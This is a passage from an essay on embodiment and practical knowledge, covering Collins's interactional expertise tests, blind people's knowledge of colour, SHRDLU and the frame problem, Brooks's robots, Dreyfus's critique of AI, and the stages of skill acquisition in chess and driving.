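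Two experiments give the motor theories some support. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether pictures showed a left or a right hand. People born with one hand made more errors than two-handed people or people who had lost a hand later, which suggests that having once controlled a hand helps with this judgement. In *Visibly Constraining an Agent Modulates Observers' Automatic False-Belief Tracking*, Low, Edwards and Butterfill (2020) found that observers' ability to track another person's false belief depended on representing what that person could do. Bosbach's patients had lost a similar ability.

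Yet the people born without arms could also infer what an actor had in mind from the way he moved. Perhaps they learned from the start to do this by sight, while Bosbach's patients grew up relying on their own motor system and lost the use of it as adults. If so, simulation is one way to understand what others are doing, and people who never had it can learn another way.

### Recognising an action and performing it

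None of this directly tests practical knowledge. A woman born without arms can recognise violin playing from a brief silent clip, but she cannot play. Likewise, a program that correctly labels the actions in a video has not thereby learned to perform them. The distinction between recognising an action and being able to do it is less sharp for a gymnastics coach who can no longer vault. She can see what went wrong in a vault and say what to change, which is a practical skill, though not the skill of vaulting.

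People born without hands have practical knowledge too, because many of them use their feet for everyday tasks. Medical Xpress (2020) describes a study that compared four people who reach and grasp with their toes with volunteers who have typical hands. The results suggest that higher motor areas of the brain hold a "blueprint" for reaching and grasping, whether a person uses fingers or toes. Merleau-Ponty would have expected something like this, since on his account a habit is not tied to particular limbs. He would have liked the word "blueprint" less, because it suggests a stored plan.

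These cases make it unlikely that practical knowledge in general depends on touch, proprioception or hands. It does not follow that a person could do without all three, let alone without a body. Each person compensated with something else the body provides. IW and KS watch their limbs, and people without hands use their feet. All of them have also spent their lives acting and finding out what happened. Madeleine, a blind woman who learned much of what she knew from books read to her, comes closer to a learner who has only words. So do blind people who know about colours, but all of these people have bodies too.

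## Learning about a practice through conversation alone

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, argued with Dreyfus from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017. Dreyfus held that nobody can understand a practice without practising it. Collins thinks people do this all the time, by talking to practitioners.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish two kinds of expertise. Someone has contributory expertise in a field if she can do its work, such as building a detector or nursing a patient. She has interactional expertise if she can talk about the work as fluently and with as good judgement as the people who do it. Practitioners normally have both, but Collins is mainly interested in people who can talk about the work without being able to do it.

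The strongest version of the idea, the "strong interactional hypothesis", holds that someone who has learned about a practice only through conversation could in principle become so fluent that no verbal test could distinguish her from a practitioner. She still could not do the work. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, accepts that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by talking about it.

One of his main arguments is based on the division of labour. A large physics project employs specialists who cannot do each other's jobs. Someone who works on the mirrors has to understand the data analysts' work well enough to fit her own to it, and she gains this understanding mostly by talking to them. An outsider who can talk to all the specialists may therefore lack only the one practical skill that each specialist has. The argument is good, but the specialist has at least done some physics, and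 she may understand her colleagues' work partly by comparing it with her own.

### A sociologist among physicists

Collins tested this on himself. In 1972 he began studying the search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time, and he spent much of the decade from the mid-1990s with the physicists. He could argue with them, even though he could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their equipment.

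In 2000 Collins had a heated discussion with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American observatory whose detectors are four kilometres long. Barish said that the team had already reduced the noise far enough in a 40-metre prototype, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked, as a physicist could well have done, whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up the laser light that the big detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement might add noise of its own, though he thought this would be a technical nuisance and not a fundamental problem.

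Collins describes a more formal test in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered by email. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers with the names removed and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

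The rules helped him by excluding mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers also edited out obvious signs of style. These restrictions are reasonable if the aim is to test whether he understood what physicists tell each other in words, but physicists also do much of their thinking in equations.

Collins took a second test in 2015, when he was going to only about one meeting a year. It had eight new questions and more participants. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32 and gave Collins 25. Three physicists in the field averaged 27, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17. The second test is more convincing than the first because the low scores show that the markers could recognise a weak answer.

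One question was why a future detector should be underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind, and he believed the physicists had got this wrong. His explanation had been the accepted one ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that ripples in the ground matter more, and he had missed the change. His mistake shows how much his understanding depended on continuing to talk with physicists, but not that he needed to do physics, since a physicist who stopped talking to her colleagues would fall behind too.

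The tests also do not isolate conversation as fully as the hypothesis requires, because Collins had visited laboratories for decades and seen the equipment at work.

### Colour-blind and blind players

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, had used the same kind of test, which they call an imitation game, with larger groups. In the best-known version, a judge with normal colour vision questions two hidden players, one who also has normal colour vision and one who is colour-blind but pretends to have it. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's report that the colour-blind players were indistinguishable from the others. Collins attributed this to their having heard colour perceivers talk all their lives.

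Judges might also fail because they ask poor questions. The Cardiff group controls for this by reversing the roles. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) explains how this worked in a later game with blind people. In the "chance" condition, blind players posed as sighted to sighted judges, who were expected to do no better than guess. In the "identify" condition, sighted players posed as blind to blind judges, who were expected to catch them. The blind players were the better imitators. This fits Collins's explanation, since blind people are immersed in sighted people's conversation, while most sighted people seldom talk to anyone who is blind.

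Collins and Evans did not really believe the strong hypothesis when they started testing blind people. They wanted to find where it failed, and were surprised that they couldn't. Blind players are a harder test than colour-blind ones, because most colour-blind people confuse only some colours and have seen plenty of others.

Arsal and colleagues may have found the limit of what conversation alone can teach about a practice. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe crossing a city junction with traffic lights, once as themselves and once while pretending to belong to the other group. All the blind participants had lost most of their sight by the age of three, though none was completely blind. Other people then judged whether each description was genuine, and their accuracy was scored on a scale where zero means guessing. Blind judges scored 0.94 at detecting sighted pretenders.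 Sighted judges scored 0.67 at detecting blind pretenders, whereas Collins's account predicts a score near zero.

So a lifetime among sighted people did not make these blind participants perfect imitators, although they did have the advantage that Collins would expect. Even that advantage is uncertain, because blind people's genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations only 184, and this difference could have helped the judges identify the sighted pretenders. The judges also could not ask questions, and questioning is what makes the original game demanding.

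### The dispute over Madeleine

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She had been blind and severely disabled from birth, and had never used her hands, even to read Braille. Yet she spoke fluently and was well informed, having learned much of what she knew from people who talked and read to her. The AI researcher Doug Lenat used her case against Dreyfus, arguing that if Madeleine could master language without an ordinary human body, a computer could too.

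Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies but disagreed about computers, because he thought that they could not become members of a society. In a 1996 review he took up Dreyfus's example of the chair. Lions would have no word for chairs, since their knees do not bend the right way for sitting on them. But Collins argued that this applies to lions as a community. A lion cub that could talk and grew up among people would learn to recognise chairs as it learned the language, whatever its knees were like.

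Collins therefore claims that a language needs a community whose members have bodies and use them, but that an individual can learn it with only enough of a body to take part in conversation. He has called this the minimal embodiment thesis.

Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine had much more of a body than that. Her body had a front and a back, and she could feel which way was up and when someone was moving her. She also had needs and feelings, and could form bonds with the people who looked after her. When someone read to her about a tired traveller hurrying home before dark, she already knew what it was to be tired and to want to be somewhere else. Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) debated the question in four parts in *Interactional expertise and embodiment*. Selinger held that a person with such a body can extrapolate from what she has done to what she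 has not.

In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins objects that this explains too much. If people could extrapolate freely, anyone who had practised anything would understand every other practice, and there would be no specialists. He is right that Selinger needs to explain what limits this extrapolation. Collins also points out that dogs and lions have bodies with a front, a back and needs, but do not learn to talk. This shows that such a body is not enough for language, but Dreyfus and Selinger's argument requires only that it is necessary.

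Collins later gave up part of his position after imagining a person who tries to learn the language of aliens. Their brains might be so unlike ours that no amount of conversation would help. He then saw that pets raise the same problem, since many dogs and cats grow up surrounded by human conversation and learn almost none of the language. Immersion in conversation therefore teaches a language only to a learner with the right kind of brain, and human brains evolved along with human bodies. Unlike a computer, Madeleine inherited such a brain, however unusual her body was. Collins now accepts that her case is less decisive against Dreyfus than he and Lenat had thought. He still believes that if engineers built something that worked like a human brain, it could learn from conversation without a body.

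Madeleine's story is also weak evidence for such a large claim. Collins and Evans call Sacks's account unreliable for this purpose, because he was not writing about how she learned language.

### What people born blind know about appearance

Colour is a cleaner test because people blind from birth cannot touch or hear it, so anything they know about it must ultimately have come from other people. John Locke thought they could learn little this way. He argued that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat the words but might suppose that yellow was a texture.

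In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The correlation between the two groups' sorting patterns, which would be 1 if they matched completely, was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

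This is odd if blind people learn what animals look like by remembering descriptions, because colour is the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with only a word or two, and nearly all of them used the same words. Their labels for shapes were long and varied from person to person, yet blind and sighted participants agreed most about shape.

Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. Blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. Half of them said that a hippopotamus has fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that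 is not a bird. This kind of inference works badly for colour because knowing that a polar bear is a bear does not tell you that it is white.

Locke would have explained the result differently, by saying that blind people can attach "round" and "rough" to things they have felt but have nothing to attach "white" to. Kim and colleagues concede that they cannot completely rule out this explanation. If Locke is right, people learn from talk only where their own senses have prepared them for it, which is close to what Dreyfus and Selinger said about Madeleine.

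Later work makes Locke's explanation less likely. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind how many colours various objects were likely to have. The blind participants gave higher numbers for things that are colourful for a reason, such as a fairy-tale book, than for things like an instruction manual, and the difference was as large as among sighted people. One blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. A text-only version of the language model GPT-4 gave similar but not identical estimates. Hauptman and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that blind and sighted people agree that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. However, only about half the blind participants in that earlier research said bananas are yellow.

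Blind people therefore seem to learn the purposes of colours more reliably than they learn which things have which colours. Locke thought people could learn much less than this about colour without seeing it.

Blind people may still use their knowledge of colour differently. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but did not use colour when they sorted the items into groups. They may have had no reason to. A yellow banana looks ready to eat to a sighted shopper, while a blind shopper has to judge ripeness by touch or smell. In Merleau-Ponty's terms, blind people can know what colour something is without the colour ever soliciting them to act.

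### What talk leaves out

Some knowledge that books and diagrams leave out is easy to put into words. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example from his early research on scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Anyone who thought of it could have written this down for the others in one sentence.

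People also learn whom to believe through conversation. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research whose earlier claims other physicists had come to reject, published a paper linking his supposed gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, but when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it, because physicists no longer took Weber seriously. A newcomer could not have learned this from the paper.

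Other things can't be learned through conversation alone. Sacks describes how Madeleine first used her hands at about sixty, after he had asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach. She got hungry, groped for it and found a bagel. She later modelled heads in clay. Decades of listening to books had taught her a lot about what hands do, but she learned to use her own by reaching for things.

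Talk can sometimes give people practical knowledge as well as knowledge about a practice. The manager of a physics project has to decide which problem to tackle next and which specialist to trust, and change the plan when something breaks. A manager who does this well has practical knowledge, even if she could not align a mirror. Much of her skill consists of listening, judging and talking, so she can acquire much of it in conversation. Collins says that Dreyfus had to maintain that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level, which is very hard to believe.

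These cases don't settle whether a learner must already have a body to benefit from talk. The experiments on colour make it unlikely that someone needs a particular sense to understand what others say about the things it reveals. But every blind participant could touch, move, get hungry and enjoy company, and so could Madeleine, apart from the use of her hands. Dreyfus and Selinger make an enabling claim, that a learner needs some such body, and only a learner with nothing but words could refute it. That learner would have to be a machine, and when Dreyfus first wrote about the subject in the 1960s, the leading AI programs followed rules that people had written.

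## Rule-based programs and Brooks's robots

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970, was one of the most impressive early rule-based programs. A person typed requests in English, and the program carried them out with an arm in a simulated world of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box.

### Facts and rules in a world of blocks

Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, prints a sample conversation that begins with a request to pick up a big red block. The program answered "OK" and picked it up. But a green block, which the person had not mentioned, was standing on the red one, so the arm first had to find a free space and move it there.

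SHRDLU did this without a camera. It had a list of simple facts, such as that B1 is a block, B1 is red, and B2 supports B3. It used the words "big", "red" and "block" to find the right object on the list. The list also showed that something was on top of this block, so the program had to clear it before lifting it. Removing the object on top became a subgoal, and finding an empty space to put it became a further subgoal. The program kept a record of these goals, so it could explain its actions. When the person later asked several times in a row why it had done something, it worked back through its goals to the original request.

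Winograd wrote much of SHRDLU's knowledge as procedures to run rather than statements to look up. An intellectualist such as Pavese, who compares practical knowledge to a computer program, might say SHRDLU knew how to stack blocks.

Winograd acknowledged how much he had left out. In one of his examples, Sam and Bill want to take some girls to the movies, but "they" have no money. Readers take "they" to be Sam and Bill because they know that whoever does the inviting usually pays. Winograd thought it would be foolish, at that stage, to try to give a program everything that people bring to a conversation, so he chose a tiny world and covered it thoroughly. Only the program's own arm moved anything in that world, so the list of facts never went out of date.

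### Dreyfus's objection to rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attacked the assumption that whatever people do intelligently can be written down as rules. A rule does not determine when it applies. "Knock before you enter a bedroom" is a good rule, but not if the house is on fire. A programmer can add an exception for emergencies, but then the program needs a rule for what counts as an emergency, and that rule will have exceptions too. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation and see what to do.

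Dreyfus's argument resembles Ryle's regress, but a computer can escape the regress and act, because its circuits carry out the lowest-level instructions without needing a further rule. The regress stops wherever the programmer stopped writing exceptions, however, and from there the program applies its last rule whether or not it suits the case. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect foolish behaviour in circumstances that nobody foresaw, though it doesn't show that a rule-based program cannot act.

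Dreyfus also attacked the assumption that the world consists of separate facts that a program can store one by one. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million facts to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the real problem was selecting the facts that mattered at the moment, rather than storing them.

### The relevance problem in a kitchen

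Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen to a guest in the sitting room. Its list of facts includes that the cup is on the counter, the tea is in the cup, the hob is lit, the curtains are green and the cat is asleep upstairs.

When the robot lifts the cup, it has to update the locations of both the cup and the tea on the list. The list does not logically imply that the curtains are still green unless somebody has added a statement that lifting a cup leaves curtains unchanged. With 1,000 facts and 100 kinds of action, the programmer might need up to 100,000 such statements, nearly all of them pointless. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. Programmers avoided much of it by having the program assume that a fact stays true unless there is a rule that the action changes it.

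That was enough for blocks, but in a house things change while the robot is working. If the cat comes downstairs and lies in the doorway while the robot is pouring tea, the robot's list still places the cat upstairs. The robot could recheck every fact before each step, but that would take too long, because it would also be checking irrelevant facts such as the colour of the curtains. To skip the curtains, it has to determine that they don't matter, and they would matter if they had caught fire. Dreyfus's relevance problem is this wider difficulty of telling which facts matter now.

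Minsky suggested giving the program descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames, each listing the facts that are normally relevant. A robot's frame for serving tea would include the cup, the guest and the route between them. If the guest starts choking on a biscuit, the robot should switch to a frame for emergencies, but the tea frame has no entry for choking. Dreyfus argued that the robot would need another frame to recognise which situation it was in, and yet another to choose that one.

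This is a strong argument against a system that has to look up what is relevant in a description. It does not apply to a system that recognises situations in another way, such as through learned responses to patterns, which is roughly how Dreyfus thought people do it.

### Brooks's robots, layer by layer

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, thought researchers were wrong to give robots a description of the world. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argues that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. Such a robot would have no record of the cat to correct. It would detect something in the doorway when it got there and steer round it.

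Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and could measure how far it had travelled. He built its control system in three layers, each of which connected sensing to movement.

The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. If *d*ᵢ is the distance to obstacle *i* and **u**ᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing toward it, the total push is proportional to

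−(**u**₁/*d*₁² + **u**₂/*d*₂² + …).

An obstacle half a metre away therefore pushed four times as hard as one at a metre. When the combined push was strong enough, Allen moved in that direction. It would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away. A separate reflex stopped it if something was right in front of it.

The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picked a random direction, combined this with the push away from obstacles, and sent the result to the motors in place of the first layer's command. The third layer looked for distant places and steered Allen toward them. Avoiding obstacles often took Allen off course, so the third layer measured where the robot had gone and corrected the heading.

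Brooks called this the subsumption architecture, because each new layer includes the behaviour of the ones below. A higher layer's message can replace a lower layer's for only about a twelfth of a second, so the higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the older behaviour returns. Brooks could also test one layer thoroughly and then add the next without changing the one he had tested.

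Herbert, a later robot, wandered into offices and took empty soda cans from desks. The parts of its program that produced its behaviour did not send each other any messages. One part found a can with a laser and drove the robot until the arm was lined up with it. The part that controlled the arm monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers, and the arm then drew back. If someone handed Herbert a can, it would take it just as if it had found the can itself.

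Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, walked over rough ground although no part of its program recorded the position of its body, or even of a whole leg. Many small links between sensors and motors produced its gait without an overall plan, just as the sphere in Merleau-Ponty's soap-film analogy forms without one.

Brooks wanted to go much further. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* sets out eight levels of competence: avoiding obstacles, wandering, exploring, building maps, noticing changes, reasoning about the world, making plans to change it, and predicting how objects will behave. He found support for this order in evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that move around well and comparatively little time to add language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move and react. He mentioned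 the opposite reading, that symbols were the breakthrough and AI can start from them, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols had performed worse than his.

### Why Dreyfus was not satisfied

Dreyfus gave a talk at MIT in 1986 urging AI researchers to read the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose account of everyday skill was close to Merleau-Ponty's. He repeated his view that the things we live among are the world itself, not a model of it in our heads. Brooks came to much the same view that year, though he denied that Heidegger had influenced him. Dreyfus called Brooks's approach an important advance but did not think it solved the relevance problem.

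He objected that the robots, like ants, responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Brooks had decided in advance what Herbert could respond to by choosing its sensors and what would trigger each behaviour. Herbert's hand closed whenever something interrupted the beam between its fingers, whether or not it was a can. The robots also did not learn. Merleau-Ponty's learner comes to see finer differences between situations as her responses succeed or fail, but Herbert could detect no more differences at its hundredth desk than at its first.

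The robot vacuum cleaner shows how much this matters in a house. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which began selling the Roomba in 2002. The early models coped well with chair legs and stairs, but some drove through dog faeces and spread it over the carpet, because it was not one of the features they responded to. In 2021 the company released a model with a camera and software trained on pictures to recognise it.

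Toto, another of Brooks's robots, is a partial exception to Dreyfus's criticism, because it learned the layout of the rooms it explored. But it did not learn what to look for, because its designers had chosen the kinds of landmark it could use, such as walls, corridors and clutter.

Dreyfus compared the two schools of AI to the two theories that Merleau-Ponty had rejected. In his comparison, Minsky was the intellectualist because he explained skill by inference from stored descriptions, and Brooks was the empiricist because he explained it by fixed responses to stimuli.

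Dreyfus was harsher about Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks set out to build with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They hoped it would speak and handle objects, but by 2007 it was in a museum, and according to Dreyfus it had achieved none of its goals. Dennett blamed a shortage of graduate students, while Dreyfus blamed the assumption that a person is a more complicated insect. He quoted his brother's joke that the first monkey to climb a tree could have claimed progress toward the moon. Brooks himself wondered in print whether researchers were missing something basic about living things.

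### Acting without a picture of the goal

Brooks and Dreyfus agreed that much intelligent behaviour needs no inner model of the world. Dreyfus also held that a skilled person needs no representation of the goal she is moving toward. In his example, a tennis player may once have followed a rule to keep her racket perpendicular to the court. Now she adjusts her stroke more subtly for each ball. She doesn't know what angle she gives the racket, so she can't be aiming for that angle.

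Dreyfus saw a difficulty here and explained it with the children's game in which one player searches for a hidden object while another calls out "hot" or "cold". The searcher does not have to know where the object is, but the caller does. Similarly, if the tennis player feels that she is getting closer to the right position, something in her would seem to know what that position is.

To answer this, Dreyfus turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied how rabbits recognise smells. On Freeman's account, learning changes the strength of the connections between neurons. When the animal meets a familiar type of situation, those connections determine which patterns of activity its brain can easily settle into. Dreyfus pictures these patterns as a landscape, in which height stands for the energy a pattern requires. Brain activity tends to run downhill toward the bottom of the nearest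 valley, and the animal moves in ways that bring the activity closer to the bottom. The valley is an attractor, a region that the system moves toward from many starting points.

A one-dimensional example shows why this requires no clue-giver. Let *x* be the state of the system and let its energy be *E* = (*x* − 3)². Suppose that *x* always changes in the downhill direction, at a rate equal to the steepness of the slope:

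rate of change of *x* = −2(*x* − 3).

If the system starts at 0, it first moves toward 3 at a rate of 6, then slows as the slope flattens and comes to rest at 3. At each moment, only the slope at its present position affects it. (Freeman's attractors are chaotic, so real brain activity would keep fluctuating within the valley instead of coming to rest.) The slope is more informative than "hot" or "cold" because it also has a direction.

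Still, the number 3 is there in the shape of the landscape, and in an animal past successes and failures put it there. Dreyfus concedes that one could call the attractor a representation in a very weak sense. V-JEPA 2, the robot model that plans toward a goal picture, has a representation in a much stronger sense, because the same network does a different task when given a different picture. Freeman's landscape has no separate goal that one could swap. The two systems differ in this respect whether or not we use the word "representation" for both. But nobody has shown that a tennis player's brain works like Freeman's landscape. Dreyfus himself extended the theory from rabbits to tennis, and he says only that the player "presumably" feels the pull of the valley as tension.

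### Searle and the electrode

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, thought that an agent must have the goal of her action in mind, or at least be able to bring it to mind. He called the state that contains this goal an intention-in-action. It represents what would count as success, and the agent experiences it as causing her movement. Otherwise, Searle argued, raising her arm would feel the same to her as having it raised by an electrode in her brain.

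Dreyfus replied that someone can be passive without being a puppet. The tennis player feels the court draw her arm into position, but unlike the patient with the electrode, she could stop if she wanted to. He agreed with Searle that her stroke can succeed or fail, and denied only that she must have the standard of success in mind while she plays.

If the umpire stops play just as a tennis player begins her swing, she lets the ball go past. Searle could say that she was trying to win the point and that hitting the ball no longer serves this purpose. Dreyfus could say that the situation has changed and no longer draws a stroke from her. Both explanations fit the example, but Searle's is more natural for her attempt to win the point, and Dreyfus's for the angle of her racket. Searle doesn't have to claim that she represents the angle, since he also held that intentions rest on a "Background"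 of abilities that don't represent anything. He and Dreyfus therefore disagree less than they seem to, at least about the details of a stroke.

### Clark's middle position

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a compromise in *Being There* (1997). He accepted that brains seldom build a neutral picture of the world and then consult it, but thought they still use inner states that stand for things. Many of these are what he called action-oriented representations, which both describe how things are and specify what to do about it.

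Toto's map is a good example. Each time Toto found a new landmark, a small piece of its program became the "place" for that landmark and linked to neighboring places. When someone pressed a button to send Toto somewhere, activity spread from the goal through the links and steered the robot from one place to the next, without a separate planner to read the map. The map represented the building, since it could be inaccurate. But Toto could use the links only to get around, not to draw a floor plan. The typist's knowledge of her keyboard is similar, as is whatever lets DF turn her hand to match the slot.

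Brooks might not have objected to this. In a passage reprinted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he protests that critics had misread him as rejecting all representation. He had ruled out traditional representations and explicit goals, but allowed partial models of the world. Dreyfus did object, and when the philosopher Michael Wheeler defended action-oriented representations as a Heideggerian idea, he discussed Wheeler's book under the heading "Pseudo Heideggerian AI". In Dreyfus's view, a skilled person leaving a room, when at her best, simply responds to the possibility of going out. She doesn't experience the door as a door or solve a problem about objects.

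Clark has the stronger argument. Dreyfus describes what the skilled person notices, and Clark's representations are supposed to explain how she acts skilfully, so they could both be right. Some tasks also require an internal representation because what matters is out of reach of the senses. The robot with the tea can see the cat in the doorway, but from the sitting room it cannot see the hob that it left lit. Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry". Sensing more often does not help unless the robot already has some reason to go back and look.

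### The critique in 2026

Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules. Doug Lenat, who had used Madeleine's case against him, made the most determined attempt to prove him wrong. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts and rules by hand, eventually millions of them. It found some commercial uses but did not produce general common sense. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart trace the rivalry back to the early 1950s, when some researchers wanted to use computers to manipulate symbols and others wanted to use them to model the brain. Successors to the second approach now dominate the field. Today's leading systems learn about everyday situations from examples and from trial and error, not from hand-written rules. Rules still work well where someone can list in advance everything that matters, as on a tax form.

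His case against representation has done less well. V-JEPA 2 relies on an inner model and an explicit goal, both of which he and Brooks thought robots should avoid. It does keep observing the world, as Brooks recommended, but much more slowly than most of Brooks's robots, which could respond to a change within a fraction of a second.

Progress also did not come in the order Brooks expected. Language models were solving mathematical problems and writing programs before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. This supports his view that moving around in an ordinary room is harder than it looks, but it counts against his claim that reasoning has to be built on top of that ability.

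The same models are a problem for Dreyfus's remedy, which for tasks other than chess was to put networks into robots with bodies like ours. If you describe the tea, the cat and the choking guest to a language model and ask what to do, its answer will normally be to help the guest. It has learned which facts matter in such a situation without having a body. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a learner needs a human body to pick out what is relevant to human beings.

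Dreyfus could answer that whoever wrote the description had already decided much of what was relevant. They mentioned the coughing and left out the curtains, the temperature of the radiator and thousands of other things in the room. A robot standing in the doorway with the cup would have to notice the coughing for itself, and then put the tea down somewhere safe on its way to the guest.

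## Chess, driving and unfamiliar games

A good host notices that a guest is choking without needing a rule that coughs matter. Dreyfus thought people acquire this sort of ability by starting with rules, which they gradually stop using. With his brother Stuart, who taught operations research at Berkeley, he described five stages that adults go through when they learn a skill from an instructor. His main examples are driving and chess.

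### From rules to intuition

Novices follow rules about features that they can recognise without any experience, such as the number on a speedometer. Dreyfus notes that a computer running a program does much the same. With practice, novices become advanced beginners, who also respond to cues that nobody can define precisely, such as the sound of a straining engine. Before long they notice more than they can deal with. They become competent by learning to choose a plan, so that they know what they can ignore.

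Choosing a plan is frightening, because no rule determines which one is right and learners can no longer blame the instructor when it fails. Dreyfus thinks they need to take these risks and care how things turn out. In learners who stay involved, success strengthens some responses and failure inhibits others, until they see what needs doing without choosing a plan. They are then proficient, but they still have to decide how to do it, whereas experts usually don't.

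| Stage | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes into second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour | Exchanges pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more points than the lost ones |
| Advanced beginner | Changes down when the engine sounds strained | Recognises a weakened king's side |
| Competent | On an off-ramp, considers speed and road surface, concludes that she is going too fast, then chooses between easing off the accelerator and braking | Decides to attack the king, and ignores the weaknesses that this creates in her own position |
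| Proficient | Sees at once that she is going too fast for a wet curve, then decides how much to slow down | Sees at once that she should attack, then calculates how |
| Expert | Slows down by the right amount without deciding to | Sees the best move |

Dreyfus cites an estimate that a master can tell apart about 50,000 types of chess position, and guesses that driving involves a similar number of situations. When something new happens, experts fall back on the methods of the competent performer.

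Gobet and Chassy point out in *Expertise and Intuition* that there is little evidence for distinct stages, though many people will recognise their own driving lessons in the five stages. The same person can be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another, as the Dreyfus brothers accept. In physics, experts also think about problems more abstractly than novices do, whereas the five stages run from the abstract to the concrete. It may be better to read the stages as five ways of handling a task, which one person can mix.

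### Julio Kaplan's sums

The brothers tried to show that an expert can play well without analysing. Julio Kaplan, a former international junior champion, played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own over a series of games. Dreyfus concluded that Kaplan simply responded to familiar patterns, much as a politician can do sums while recognising faces in a receiving line.

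Gobet and Chassy complain that the brothers do not say how far apart the two players were, whether Kaplan played differently without the sums, or how the odd conditions affected his opponent. These gaps matter a good deal. Under the usual chess rating system, a player rated *d* points above her opponent can expect to score, on average,

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Suppose that Kaplan was normally 150 points stronger. He would then expect about 7 points from ten games. If the sums made him play 100 points worse, he would still expect about 5.7, and would still have more than held his own. Nobody could reliably tell these two cases apart from a short series of games.

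The test shows that one very strong player could play good chess with much of his attention elsewhere, but it does not show that the sums had no effect on his play or that they stopped him from looking a few moves ahead. In better-controlled experiments with many players, Trevor Robbins and colleagues found that a second task chosen to occupy control of attention made people's moves substantially worse. The positions in those experiments called for exact short-term calculation, so Dreyfus could say that Kaplan won by long-range strategy. Gobet and Chassy think this unlikely, because nearly every game between masters reaches a point where exact calculation decides it.

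### Search and memory

Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who studies chess players, agrees with Dreyfus that intuition is real. In one of his experiments, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds each, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 per cent. But strong players do play worse with less time. Gobet and Herbert Simon found that Garry Kasparov played about 100 rating points below his usual level when he took on several strong opponents at once. They called the drop slight, but critics replied that it would have moved him from first in the world to about sixtieth.

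Simon attributed intuition to memory. Chess masters can look at a position for five seconds and then reproduce it almost perfectly. According to Simon, they see familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", and each chunk brings to mind a move that has often worked. A certain arrangement of pawns around the king, for example, suggests sacrificing a bishop. The Dreyfus brothers objected that a position contains several chunks and would therefore suggest several moves, and that Simon did not explain how the player chooses one. They thought experts respond to the position as a whole.

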